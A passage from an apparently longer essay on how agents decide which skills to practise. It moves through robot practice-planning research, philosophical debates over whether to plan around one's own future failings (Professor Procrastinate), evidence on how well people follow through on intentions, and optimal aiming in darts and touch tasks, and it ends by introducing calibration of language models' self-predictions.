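A bandit agent gets a separate reward from each action, but a robot usually needs several skills in sequence to get any reward. A robot that can grasp toys but can't open the drawer will not tidy a room. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) therefore have a robot estimate how likely each skill is to work and extrapolate how much practice would raise that chance. The robot then chooses what to practise by using a planner to work out how much each improvement would help with the tasks it expects to face.

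Suppose nine tasks in ten require the robot to open a drawer and grasp an object, and the tenth requires only sweeping. Its present chances of success at the three skills and the predicted gains from one practice session might be:

| Skill | Chance now | Chance after practice | Gain in overall task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Grasp object | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
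| Sweep | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The robot should practise grasping because it needs to grasp much more often than it needs to sweep, even though sweeping is its weakest skill and the one it would improve fastest.

The robot also has to get into position to practise. In one of the simulated environments, it had to carry out up to 19 skills in a row before it could practise sweeping two toys into a bin. In simulation, the method needed less practice than several alternatives. Kumar and colleagues also tested it on a real robot, which improved at two long tasks after a few hours of practising by itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the results for a Spot robot with an arm. After one to three hours of practice, the share of test tasks it solved rose from 0% to 80% in one environment and from 53% to 93% in another.

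This method looks only one round of practice ahead, which can be a serious weakness. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills, each with a 0.1 chance of working. Skill 1 alone earns a reward of 1. Skills 2 and 3 earn a reward of 4, but only if both work. Each practice session raises one skill's chance of working by 0.1, and the robot has 20 sessions.

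At the start, the robot's best plan is to rely on skill 1, for an expected reward of 0.1. One session on skill 1 raises this to 0.2, while one session on skill 2 makes the plan that uses skills 2 and 3 worth only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. The robot therefore practises skill 1 until it is perfect, and ends with a reward of 1. If it had spent nine sessions each on skills 2 and 3, it would have earned 4.

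The best choice depends on how many sessions are available. With six, practising skill 1 gives 0.7 and dividing the sessions between the other two skills gives 0.64. With eight, practising skill 1 gives 0.9 and dividing the sessions gives 1.0.

Vats and colleagues' own method plans the whole practice period at once. It predicts that a skill with competence p will reach

min(1, p + Δb)

after b sessions, where Δ is a running average of the gains the robot has made so far. It then finds the division of sessions that gives the highest expected reward. In a simulated tidying task with three drawers of increasing value and difficulty, it chose the easiest drawer when it had 100 practice attempts, the middle one with 150 and the most valuable with 250. The one-step method kept to the easiest drawer throughout. On a real robot arm, Vats and colleagues' method practised starting a toaster when it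 had 30 attempts. With 60, it practised opening and closing a microwave to make oatmeal, which earned twice the reward.

They prove that their method finds the best possible timetable, but the proof assumes that the predicted learning curves are correct. Suppose a skill now works 20% of the time and has been gaining 5 percentage points a session. The straight-line formula predicts 70% after 10 sessions and 100% after 20. A curve that flattens gradually, which their method can also use, might predict 71% and 89%. After 20 sessions, a task that needs four such skills in a row would always succeed under the first prediction, but only 63% of the time under the second.

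*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes a related rule that a robot should practise for tasks with a high reward and a large gap between its present success and the success it could reach. This sensibly leaves out tasks the robot has already mastered. But a new learner doesn't know how much success it could reach, so applying the rule still requires a way to predict the learning curve.

### Finding and filling a gap

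A robot may also lack a skill altogether. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a two-armed laboratory robot that looks for such gaps before it carries out an unfamiliar procedure. The system breaks the written instructions into operations, has a person check them, and compares them with a library of skills that have passed its tests. If no skill or combination of skills covers an operation, the system uses its tools to build a new skill, for example by training a control policy or adapting a recorded movement. It asks a person for demonstrations when it needs them.

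A new skill must succeed in at least 60% of practice trials before the robot tries it as part of the whole procedure. The system then checks that each step leaves the equipment in the state the next step requires, and adds the skill to the library if the sequence passes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on real hardware with two tasks. In the first, the robot transferred liquid to a plate and loaded the plate into an incubator. It started with an empty library and acquired 20 skills. The second task, washing a plate, took 24 skills. The robot reused 17 of them unchanged, revised two and learned five new ones. People spent 360 minutes helping with the first task and 114 with the second. That is 18 minutes for each new or revised skill in the first task and about 16 in the second, so most of the saving came from having fewer skills to learn or revise.

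In 50 runs of each task, the robot completed the 20-step task 66% of the time and the 31-step task 58% of the time. When it couldn't retry or correct a failed step, it completed them 54% and 40% of the time. The individual skills succeeded 97% of the time on average, but if failures are independent, 20 steps at that rate all succeed only about 53% of the time.

The robot learned no new skills during these test runs, and stopped if it needed one it didn't have. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a robot can find gaps in its skills and fill them with human help while preparing for a task, but not that it can notice a missing skill partway through a run, learn it and carry on unaided. BioAgent also doesn't need to judge whether a skill is worth learning, since the procedure requires that skill.

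Agentic Skill Discovery goes further in choosing its own goals. According to the survey of physical AI, a language model proposes the next task based on the robot's existing skills and past failures. The system keeps a new skill only if a model that interprets images confirms that it worked. In simulation, the system succeeded at least 90% of the time on 17 of 22 tasks.

### Transfer, damage and plateaus

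A system can get better at a skill in practice without doing better elsewhere. BioAgent's two tasks had 19 skills in common, but the robot could reuse only 17 without changes. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a system that revises a skill that fails for the same reason in several tasks, and starts each new task from a copy of the existing task that needs the most similar skills. The robots in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) combine data from old skills with new demonstrations, so people have to teach less from scratch. In both cases, someone or something still has to check that the old skill suits the new task.

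A learner can also give a skill too much credit. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied written skills, which are instructions that a language model can consult, by running the same 240 tasks with and without the relevant skill. The model succeeded on 227 tasks with the skill, but it succeeded on 204 of those without the skill too. The skill made the difference on 23 tasks and hurt on seven. A learner that only counts successes after practice can overrate the practice in the same way, because it doesn't see how it would have done without practising.

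Practice can be harmful too. The bandit model counts a bad trial as a low payoff and lets the agent try again, but a robot that drops a flask may not have another to practise with. If each session has a 1% chance of breaking a robot beyond repair, the chance that it breaks within 20 sessions is 18%. In BioAgent, a milder version of this problem arises when the robot transfers only part of a liquid. The robot can repeat the movement, but the plate may then contain the wrong amount, so the system checks what the failed attempt has changed before it allows another.

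Even ordinary practice wears out machinery and takes up people's time. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) proposes weighing the expected gain in competence against robot time, joint movement and interruptions to the operator. Its pilot test could not show whether this improves learning, because the robot's skills stayed fixed and it had only one permitted task in each situation.

Plateaus are harder to handle because they look the same as reaching one's limit. Suppose action B yields a reward of 10 on its first use, 20 on the next several, and 100 after that. When B's third use brings no gain, R-ed-UCB lowers its estimate for B to 20 and returns to A for good. Vats and colleagues' running average has a similar weakness, since a few sessions without progress bring the predicted gain close to zero.

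Persistence helps only if the plateau ends soon enough. Ravichandran analyses this as a model of grit, in which an agent can keep to a safe action or work at one that pays off only after a certain number of uses. Suppose the agent has 50 choices. The safe action pays 40, and the skill pays nothing until the agent has practised it a certain number of times, and 100 per use after that. The agent's total depends on how long it is willing to go without any payoff:

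| When the agent gives up if it sees no payoff | Total if the skill takes 10 uses | Total if the skill takes 30 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After 5 uses | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| After 15 uses | 4,000 | 1,400 |

The agent that gives up after 15 uses does best if the skill takes 10 and worst if it takes 30. If these are the only two possibilities, trying for 15 uses is better than never starting when the chance that the skill takes 10 is above about 0.23. The agent can't estimate that chance from its own first 10 attempts, since they bring no reward in either case, so it has to rely on what it knows about other learners or similar skills.

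## Should an agent count on its own later choices?

Persisting with a skill through a long run of unrewarded attempts can be the best plan, but only for an agent that will persist. A programmer can ensure that a bandit algorithm does. A pianist who resolves in January to practise until June may give up in March, and she may know from experience that this is likely. Philosophers disagree about whether she should plan around her probable failure or choose as if she will do what she thinks best.

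### Professor Procrastinate

Much of the debate concerns an example that the philosopher Holly Goldman introduced in 1978 and that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that he will soon present to a possible employer. From best to worst, the possible results are:

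- She accepts and writes the comments, and the student gets a first-rate job offer.
- She declines, and the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate offer.
- She accepts but never writes the comments, and the student gets no offer.

Nothing prevents her from writing the comments. But if she accepts, she will freely put the work off until it is too late.

It seems that Professor Procrastinate ought to accept and write the comments, because that is the best thing she can do. It also seems that she ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst result. But on the standard logic of obligation, if she ought to accept and write the comments, then she ought to accept. So she ought to accept and also ought to decline, and she can't do both.

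### Choosing by what one would do

Actualists hold that an agent should compare what would actually happen if she took each available option, including what she would later choose. On this view, Professor Procrastinate should decline.

The best argument for actualism comes from cases where only the agent's interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes a woman, Smith, who would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying. If she buys a plane ticket, she will not board the plane. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. If she ignores it and buys the ticket, she will waste her money.

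Actualism is least attractive when the agent's later choices are wicked. Suppose a murderer could easily kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will stop there. An actualist has to conclude that he ought to kill someone today. More generally, critics object that actualism lets people escape obligations by being disposed to behave badly. It implies, for example, that Professor Procrastinate has no duty to help the student properly, only because she wouldn't do it.

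Jackson and Pargetter avoid part of this objection by making what someone ought to do depend on which alternatives we are comparing. If the alternatives are accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline. If they are complete courses of action, she ought to accept and write the comments. Jackson and Pargetter therefore give up the rule that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. They point out that she can still avoid doing anything wrong by accepting and writing the comments, because accepting would then not lead to the worst result and she would have had no obligation to decline. Their view is consistent, but it doesn't much help a professor who has to answer the student's email today and expects to put off writing the comments.

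### Choosing by what one could do

Possibilists hold that an agent should find the best course of action she could take over the rest of her life, and do the first part of it now. Professor Procrastinate should therefore accept. Michael Zimmerman, who defends possibilism, argues that a person's obligations depend on what she can control. The professor can control whether she writes the comments, so her laziness doesn't release her from the obligation to write them. Possibilists can also keep the standard logic of obligation.

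The main objection is that someone who acts on a possibilist obligation may bring about a disaster. Suppose the student will take his own life if he gets no job offer. Possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, even though she will never write the comments. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she will not write the comments.

They give a similar reply to the objection that a friend who knew the professor well would advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares her to a contrary child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, although he ought to. Good advice can therefore be false. This reply explains what a friend should say, but it is less helpful to the professor when she is deciding for herself. If she follows the true principle,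 she accepts and harms the student. To avoid this, she has to follow her conditional obligation, which is what an actualist would have told her to do.

Possibilism also gives a person no reason to improve her chance of following through. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could donate his spare income to charity tomorrow. He will do so if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but not if he plays video games. Reading and then donating would be as good as playing and then donating, so a possibilist has to allow Andy to play, even though he will then keep his money.

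### Choosing what one can secure now

Securitism is a compromise between these views. An agent takes into account only the later failures that she can do nothing about now. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* defines a set of acts as securable at a given time if the agent can form an intention at that time that would lead her to perform them.

A securitist distinguishes two professors whom a simple actualist would treat alike. The first will put off writing the comments whatever she intends today. The second will fail to write them only because she would accept without meaning to, and she would write them if she decided today to do so. The securitist thinks the first should decline and the second should accept and write the comments. It would be odd for the second to decline because her promise would be insincere, when she can make a sincere one.

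Goldman's example of a driver shows why an agent should not take her present choices as given. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is going to change lanes without speeding up, which will disrupt traffic. Given that she will change lanes, she should speed up, because that would disrupt traffic less. Given that she will not speed up, she should stay in her lane. But if she does both, she will speed up in her own lane and hit the truck. Since she controls both her lane and her speed, she should compare all four combinations. The best is to stay in her lane at her present speed.

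Douglas Portmore extends this to attitudes. He argues that we have as much control over our beliefs, desires and intentions as over our voluntary actions, so we should not treat it as fixed that we will form the wrong attitudes. In *What Are Our Options?*, he takes an agent's options to be the actions that are "scrupulously securable" by her. "Scrupulously" rules out plans that depend on attitudes she ought not to have. Suppose someone will eat a healthy dinner at six only if he convinces himself at two, against all the evidence, that his life depends on it. Eating that dinner is not one of his options at two, because he ought not to form that belief.

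The hardest case for securitism comes from Jacob Ross. Sally is a good person, but kidnappers will corrupt her over the next five years. She will then still be able to refrain from killing anyone, but no intention she can form today would ensure that she does. The best she can secure today is that she kills one person rather than two. For a securitist, killing one person is therefore a permissible part of her plan today, although she will be obliged to kill nobody when the time comes. Securitists can reply that Sally should treat choices she can't yet control as she would treat another person's. That seems right for planning, since she might ask someone to lock her up, but it is strange to call the killing permissible at any time.

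Hedden reaches the actualist's answer about the professor by restricting her options to decisions. She can decide to decline, or decide to accept and leave open whether she will write the comments. If she believes outright that she would never write them, then on Bratman's account she cannot decide to accept and write. Even if she could, that decision would have low expected utility, because she would not carry it out. So she ought to decide to decline, and there is no sense in which she ought to accept and write. Restricting her options in this way removes the contradiction without changing the logic of obligation.

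Hedden's answer depends on what the professor believes she will do, whereas the usual versions of the other three views depend on the facts. If she believes she won't write the comments but in fact would, an actualist can say that she ought to accept, while Hedden would say that she ought to decline.

### The pianist's threshold

The pianist has the same kind of choice, except that she has only a probability of giving up. Let q now stand for that probability, and not for the probability that she finishes. The plan to practise is then worth 50 − 20q, which is more than the easy piece's 40 only if q is below 0.5. The standard definitions refer to what an agent would do, but we can extend them to probabilities:

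| View | If q is 0.2 (plan worth 46) | If q is 0.7 (plan worth 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Hard piece | Easy piece |
| Possibilism | Hard piece | Hard piece |
| Securitism | Hard piece | Easy piece, unless a resolve she could form now would bring q below 0.5 |
| Hedden's view | Decide on the hard piece | Decide on the easy piece, unless a different decision would bring q below 0.5 |

A possibilist can still count the 0.3 chance that she will fail in June even if she practises to the end, because she does not control that. But the possibilist ignores q, because she will be able to practise on each evening of the spring.

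For a securitist, much depends on how q changes with the agent's present attitudes. Suppose she is inclined to start on the hard piece and see how it goes, which makes q 0.7, but q would be 0.2 if she firmly resolved to practise on fixed evenings. An actualist asks only what would happen if she chose the hard piece, gets a value of 36, and recommends the easy one. A securitist also compares the resolutions she could make, and finds that the firm one is worth 46. Hedden can agree, because deciding to practise on fixed evenings is different from deciding to see how it goes.

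She still couldn't be sure of finishing. Portmore (2014), in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Choice*, argues that an action is obligatory only if every set of attitudes the agent may permissibly have is certain to lead to it. If she would have a 0.2 chance of giving up even with the best attitudes, she isn't obliged in January to practise to the end. She ought instead to form the right intentions and take the steps they lead to.

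Suppose a resolution alone would leave q at 0.7, but a strict teacher would reduce it to 0.1. The lessons would lower her utility by 3 without improving her playing. With the teacher, the plan is worth 50 − 2 − 3 = 45, which is better than the easy piece. An actualist, a securitist and Hedden can all tell her to hire the teacher. But a possibilist has to regard the lessons as a waste, because she could practise to the end without them, which is worth 50. If she follows the possibilist's advice, she can expect 36. This is a serious weakness in possibilism as a guide to long projects, because possibilism leaves out the value of anything that merely helps a person to keep going.

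One response is to accept two kinds of "ought". Timmerman and Cohen defend hybridism, on which what a person ought to do in the practical sense depends partly on her failings, and can be something wrong now that prevents her from doing something worse later. The pianist could then say that she ought to practise without help and that, since she won't, she ought in the practical sense to hire the teacher. She would use the practical "ought" to decide what to do in January and the other to judge herself in June.

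### Is a piece she cannot yet play already an option?

If someone can do whatever she could do one step at a time, some of her options are absurd. Portmore (2015), in *Maximalism and Rational Control*, describes Saru, a five-year-old playing with a computer keyboard. To cure cancer, he only needs to type an email that explains how. He can press any key he intends to press, so some series of intentions would lead him to type it. The view that Portmore calls schedulism, and attributes to Feldman and Zimmerman, therefore implies that curing cancer is one of Saru's options. Someone who has never touched a piano would also already have the option of playing a slow piece perfectly, as long as she could press each key at the right moment if she intended to.

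Portmore instead requires that an agent have present control over an act for it to be an option. Suppose that whatever he does or intends tonight, he will hit the snooze button when his alarm goes off at five. Then getting up at five to exercise is not an option for him tonight, though it may become one when the alarm rings. Saru has no present control over whether he types the cure either, because he doesn't know what to type.

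On this account, in January the pianist does not have the option of playing the hard piece well that evening, since no intention she can form would reliably produce a good performance. She also lacks the option of playing it well in June, because even after five months of practice she would have a 0.3 chance of failing. But she may have the option of practising until June and then attempting it. This depends on whether her present attitudes can ensure that she practises, not on whether she can already play the piece.

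She doesn't need to be able to intend every step now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Portmore's example of someone starting a PhD, who cannot yet intend to write about an idea she has not studied. She may still be able to secure the degree by intending to enrol and do the work as it comes. Similarly, a learner can count a distant skill among the possible results of her options before she understands what it involves. We then include the uncertainty about her later abilities in the outcomes, as we did when we replaced "play the hard piece well" with an attempt.

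A possibilist would count practising and then attempting the piece as an option even if nothing she could do in January would secure it. She can practise tonight, and if she does, she will be able to practise again tomorrow, and so on until June. So people who hold the two views can agree about what she is able to do at every moment and still disagree about her options in January.

### Predicting and deciding

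The pianist may be unsure whether the piano in the hall will be in tune and whether she will practise next Tuesday. She can only find out about the piano, but she can settle whether she will practise by deciding. For her teacher, both are questions about what will happen.

She may not know which kind of uncertainty she has about a choice two months away. If she can settle in January what she will do in March, she should decide to practise. If she can't, she should estimate q as she would for anyone else. She would buy expensive lessons she never takes if she assumed that she could settle every later choice now, but she could also use prediction as an excuse for not making the decisions she can make now.

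In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White describes a friend who has just received a large sum of money and predicts that he will gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his home. His excuse is that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He may well be right, but something is wrong with his attitude, because he is treating a choice he has yet to make as if it were outside his control.

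Some philosophers explain what is wrong by saying that prediction and decision belong to separate points of view, and that a person who is deciding must set aside predictions about her choice. Hieronymi (2026) argues against this in *Prediction and Decision*, using cases in which people predict that they will do what they also have strong reason to do. Suppose your best friend is certain that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You expect to adopt, but you haven't decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons as she predicts you will. As you work through them, you don't need to forget her prediction. If anything, you will become more confident that she knows you well.

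Hieronymi responds to the objection that a person can decide something only if she regards it as open. She says it need only be open in the sense that it depends on her decision. She contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness whatever the patient does. It would make no sense for the patient to decide whether to become ill, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption does depend on the decision, although it is certain. So uncertainty about an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a decision to make.

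If confidence in one's own resolve can be a good reason to start something difficult, evidence of weakness can be a good reason not to. Hieronymi therefore denies that Professor Procrastinate's mistake is to predict her own behavior. The problem is that the professor's reasons support finishing the comments, while her evidence about herself suggests that she won't. Ideally, she would find a way to make the two agree, for example by betting that she will finish. If she can't, Hieronymi thinks she should decline, because simply resolving to do better would be irresponsible when the student's career is at stake. Hieronymi regards the need to plan around one's own likely behavior as an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

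This is a good argument against a blanket ban on self-prediction, but it does not show that every use of self-prediction is acceptable. In another of White's examples, Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal it eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will impress the popular crowd. White proposes that people should not use their own predicted failings to gain benefits they would have to give up if they were more virtuous or strong-willed. He allows that Pierre might reveal the secret now if he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would harm his friend much more.

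White's rule clearly applies to a pianist who skips practice in February because she expects to give up in March anyway, since she is using her weakness to get an evening off. It is harder to apply to her choice in January. If she chooses the easy piece because q is 0.7, part of what she gains is free evenings, which a more resolute pianist would have given up. If she may not count the burden of practising, the hard piece is worth 70 when she finishes and 40 when she switches, so she should choose it however weak she is. A better reading is that she may count effort that would achieve nothing. A resolute pianist would also want to avoid such effort, so avoiding it isn't a benefit that depends on being weak.

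### How well people follow through

Several studies give some idea of how large q might be and whether people can change it. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed the contracts and attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract that cost more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, they missed out on about $600 in savings over their whole membership.

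DellaVigna and Malmendier think people were most likely overconfident about their future self-control. If so, many members chose as a possibilist would, by paying based on how often they could go rather than how often they would. But some may have chosen the contract because making extra visits free would encourage them to go. At 4.3 visits a month, the pass would cost $43, so the encouragement would have to be worth at least $27 a month to them. The records show what members paid and how often they went, but not why they chose the contract.

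In psychology, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had successfully strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. Compared with control groups, the average intention rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ), but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The average person in the treated groups scored higher than roughly 75% of the control groups on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. Because these were experiments, they are better evidence than surveys that intentions influence behaviour. However, the two figures compare groups and do not count kept and broken intentions, so they don't show that people carry out about half of what they intend.

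People can become more likely to do what they intend by deciding in advance when and how they will act. An if-then plan for the pianist might be "If I have finished dinner, then I will sit down at the piano." Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests of such plans and found average benefits of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated and had rehearsed them. Many of the tests concerned simpler tasks than five months of practice, so the pianist can't assume she would benefit as much.

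An actualist can use these findings directly to estimate q, though the pianist's own record with earlier pieces may be a better guide than an average over strangers. A securitist needs to know how low q would be if she formed the best intentions she could. She cannot learn this from the gym records, because they include people who never tried to make a better plan. The experiments on if-then plans are more useful to her. If making such a plan reduced q from 0.6 to 0.4, the value of the hard piece would rise from 38 to 42, and she should make the plan and choose the hard piece.

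No such figure would refute a possibilist. He can accept that most people give up and still hold that they ought not to, just as evidence that people often lie does not show that lying is permissible. Only evidence that people were unable to continue could count against him, and a low rate of follow-through does not show whether they were unable to practise or could have and didn't. The pianist can't tell which is true of her from her own record alone either.

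## How well can agents know what they are able to do?

A pianist who is sure to practise until June still has to estimate how likely she is to succeed then. Hedden counts only decisions as options so that agents can know what their options are, but his hiker still needs to estimate the probability that she will be swept away. Pollock's measure and the Markov decision process require similar probabilities, and an agent that is wrong about its own skill will get bad recommendations from either.

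How far agents can safely misjudge their abilities depends on the choice they face. Practising to the end and then attempting the hard piece is worth 100p − 20 to the pianist, where p is her chance of success in June. The easy piece is worth 40, so the hard piece is the better choice if p is above 0.6. If p is really 0.7, she will choose correctly whether she thinks it is 0.61 or 0.95. If p is really 0.5 and she thinks it is 0.7, she will give up the easy piece for an attempt worth only 30.

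### Where to aim at a dartboard

In darts, the scoring is the same for everyone, so the best place to aim depends only on the player's accuracy. The board has 20 numbered wedges, and a narrow ring across them triples the score. The highest-scoring target is the treble 20, worth 60, but the wedges on either side are worth only 5 and 1.

The statisticians Ryan Tibshirani, Andrew Price and Jonathan Taylor worked out the best aim for each level of accuracy in *A Statistician Plays Darts* (2011). They assume that darts scatter around the aiming point in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. The expected score from aiming at a point a is then

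E(a) = Σ (score of region R) × P(dart lands in R | a, σ)

where the sum runs over all the regions of the board. This is the expected utility formula, with points in place of utilities. A computer can evaluate it for every point on the board and pick the highest.

The treble 20 is 8 millimetres deep and about 32 wide. A player with a σ of 5 millimetres hits it with nearly 60% of her darts, and a player with a σ of 20 hits it with about 9%. Treble 20 is the best target if σ is below about 16 millimetres. Above that, the best target is near the treble 19, because its neighbours are worth 7 and 3. As σ increases further, the best target moves towards the middle of the board and ends up slightly below and to the left of the bullseye. Contrarian's *Statistician's guide to darts* (2012) notes that for a very poor player, just hitting the board is an achievement. According to Science Focus' *Where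 on the dartboard should useless players aim?*, a dart that lands at random on the board scores around 12, which is more than many beginners get by aiming at the 20s.

A simpler calculation shows the same pattern. COMAP's *dartboards and math modeling where to aim*, a teaching exercise, ignores the trebles and supposes that half of a player's darts hit the chosen wedge and a quarter hit each neighbour. Aiming at 20 then scores 11.5 on average, but aiming at 7, which lies between 19 and 16, scores 12.25. We can extend this to more accurate players:

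| Share of darts that hit the chosen wedge | Aim at 20 | Aim at 19 | Aim at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.25 |
| 0.6 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 16.6 | 16.2 | 9.1 |

Underrating one's own skill can be a worse mistake than overrating it. A darts novice who hits the chosen wedge half the time loses 0.75 points a dart by aiming where experts aim. An expert who thought she was a novice would aim at 7 and score 9.1 points a dart instead of 16.6, a loss of 7.5.

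A player can estimate her σ from her own results. According to Maths Careers, Tibshirani and his colleagues wrote a program that does this from the scores of 50 darts aimed at the bullseye. If she measured where each dart landed, 50 throws would usually give σ to within about 14%, but scores alone contain less information. One number may also be too simple to describe her skill, because a player's errors can be larger in one direction than the other. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024) extend the analysis to such players in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*. Even professionals' records can contain too little data for a detailed model of their skill. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players*, Haugh and Wang (2023) studied the top 16 players of the 2019 season and supplemented each player's results with the pattern for the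 group to deal with gaps in the data.

### Aiming with an unsteady hand

People aim well in some laboratory tasks without any such calculation. In 2003 Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a screen quickly. Touching a green circle earned points, and touching a red circle that partly overlapped it lost points. Hurried touches land some millimetres from where people aim, so someone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes touch the red one. The best place to aim is slightly off the middle, away from the red circle. How far off depends on the size of the penalty and how widely the person's touches scatter.

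Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) report in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* that participants moved their aim as the penalties changed, and earned between 92.0% and 106.9% of the expected earnings from the best possible aim. Luck accounts for the scores above 100%. These scores are some evidence that people know how much their hands scatter, but they may not be enough to show it.

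But a person can do almost as well with the wrong aim. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, work through one arrangement of the circles, using the scatter of one of Trommershäuser's participants. Green alone is worth 100 points, red alone loses 100, and the overlap scores nothing:

| Aim | Chance of red only | Chance of overlap | Chance of green only | Expected points |
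|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the green circle | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 84 |
| Slightly further from red (best) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 88 |
| Further still | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 85 |
| Much too far | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 63 |

Someone who used the third aim would lose only three points a turn, and the usual statistical test could not distinguish her from a perfect player. Expected scores change little near the best aim because the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. Halving a small error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

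Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who falsely believed that her touches were spread evenly over a disc. Real touches cluster near the aiming point and thin out with distance. Her aim was still less than a millimetre from the best one on average, and she earned 97.0% of the maximum, so her performance on the aiming task cannot distinguish her from someone who knows the true pattern.

### Which target is easier to hit?

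Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a task that would reveal false beliefs. Eighteen people first practised touching targets under a time limit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. Participants then saw pairs of targets, each made up of a rectangle and a circle, and chose the one they thought was easier to hit. At the end they attempted a few of their chosen targets for money, so they had a reason to choose well.

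Suppose the standard deviation of someone's aim is 4 millimetres horizontally and 5.8 vertically. She will hit an upright rectangle 8 millimetres wide and 16 tall about 57% of the time, but only about 49% of the time if we turn it on its side. If she thinks her aim scatters equally in all directions, she will consider both orientations equally easy to hit.

Eight of the 18 chose as if they were comparing only areas, which can be a serious mistake. A strip 4 millimetres wide and 50 millimetres long has a larger area than a circle with a radius of 7 millimetres, but someone with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres in every direction would hit the strip 38% of the time and the circle 78%. The other ten allowed for their scatter, and most judged its overall size fairly well. But all ten underestimated how elongated it was, and eight chose as if it were round.

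This is strong evidence that people can perform well with a false model of themselves. It is less clear that people use the same false model when they reach for a target, since judging a target and reaching for it may draw on different knowledge. The experiment measured only which target in each pair a person considered easier, so someone could rank every pair correctly and still believe she hits 90% of targets when she hits 60%.

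Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, looked at how people treat the probabilities themselves. They turned gambles into targets. If a person's touches scatter equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, she hits a circle of radius r with probability

1 − e^(−r²/2σ²)

so for someone with a σ of 4 millimetres, a 0.5 chance of winning becomes a circle with a radius of 4.7 millimetres. The same people chose between gambles described in numbers and between equivalent gambles on their own movements. For the second experiment, whose design Wu (2009) sets out in a supplement, the researchers used 120 pairs of gambles with prizes from $30 to $150 and probabilities from 0.2 to 0.96.

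People took more risks when the gamble depended on their own movements. In choices between numerical gambles, people tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. When they had to hit a target themselves, they did the reverse, giving too much weight to a high chance of success. Suppose a target is worth 50 points and someone who hits it 80% of the time treats her chance as 90%. She will value the attempt at 45 points and prefer it to a certain 42, although it is worth only 40 on average.

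Jarvstad and colleagues question the popular contrast between skilled movement, which researchers often call optimal, and deliberate choice, which they often call irrational. Experiments on movement usually give people many attempts and show them the results, while experiments on deliberate choice often describe a gamble once and give no feedback. Researchers also compare a person's earnings in a movement task with the best possible earnings, so small errors count for little, but in a choice task they look for any violation of the axioms of decision theory.

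In two experiments, people had a limited time to touch either a small target worth 100 points or a large one worth 50 points in the first experiment and 75 in the second. They lost 25 points for a miss. The small target was the better choice if the chance of hitting it was more than 0.6 times the chance of hitting the large one in the first experiment, or 0.8 times in the second. The participants did not make the best use of their time or precision, though the standard analysis might have classed them as optimal. Simulations also showed that the same person could pass or fail the test of optimality depending on how hard the task was.

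The standard analysis takes a person's scatter as given and tests only whether she aims well, so it doesn't detect precision she could have gained but didn't. Suppose someone rushes and her standard deviation is 5 millimetres, when she could have reduced it to 4 within the time allowed. She will hit a circle with a radius of 8 millimetres 72% of the time instead of 86%, but if she aims at its centre, the analysis will rate her performance as optimal. So a person may know how well she does without knowing how well she could do if she used all the time allowed.

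### Can language models predict their own success?

Researchers can ask a language model for the probability that it will complete a task, then have it attempt the task. They use the results to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the model succeeds. Discrimination is how well the model gives higher estimates to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

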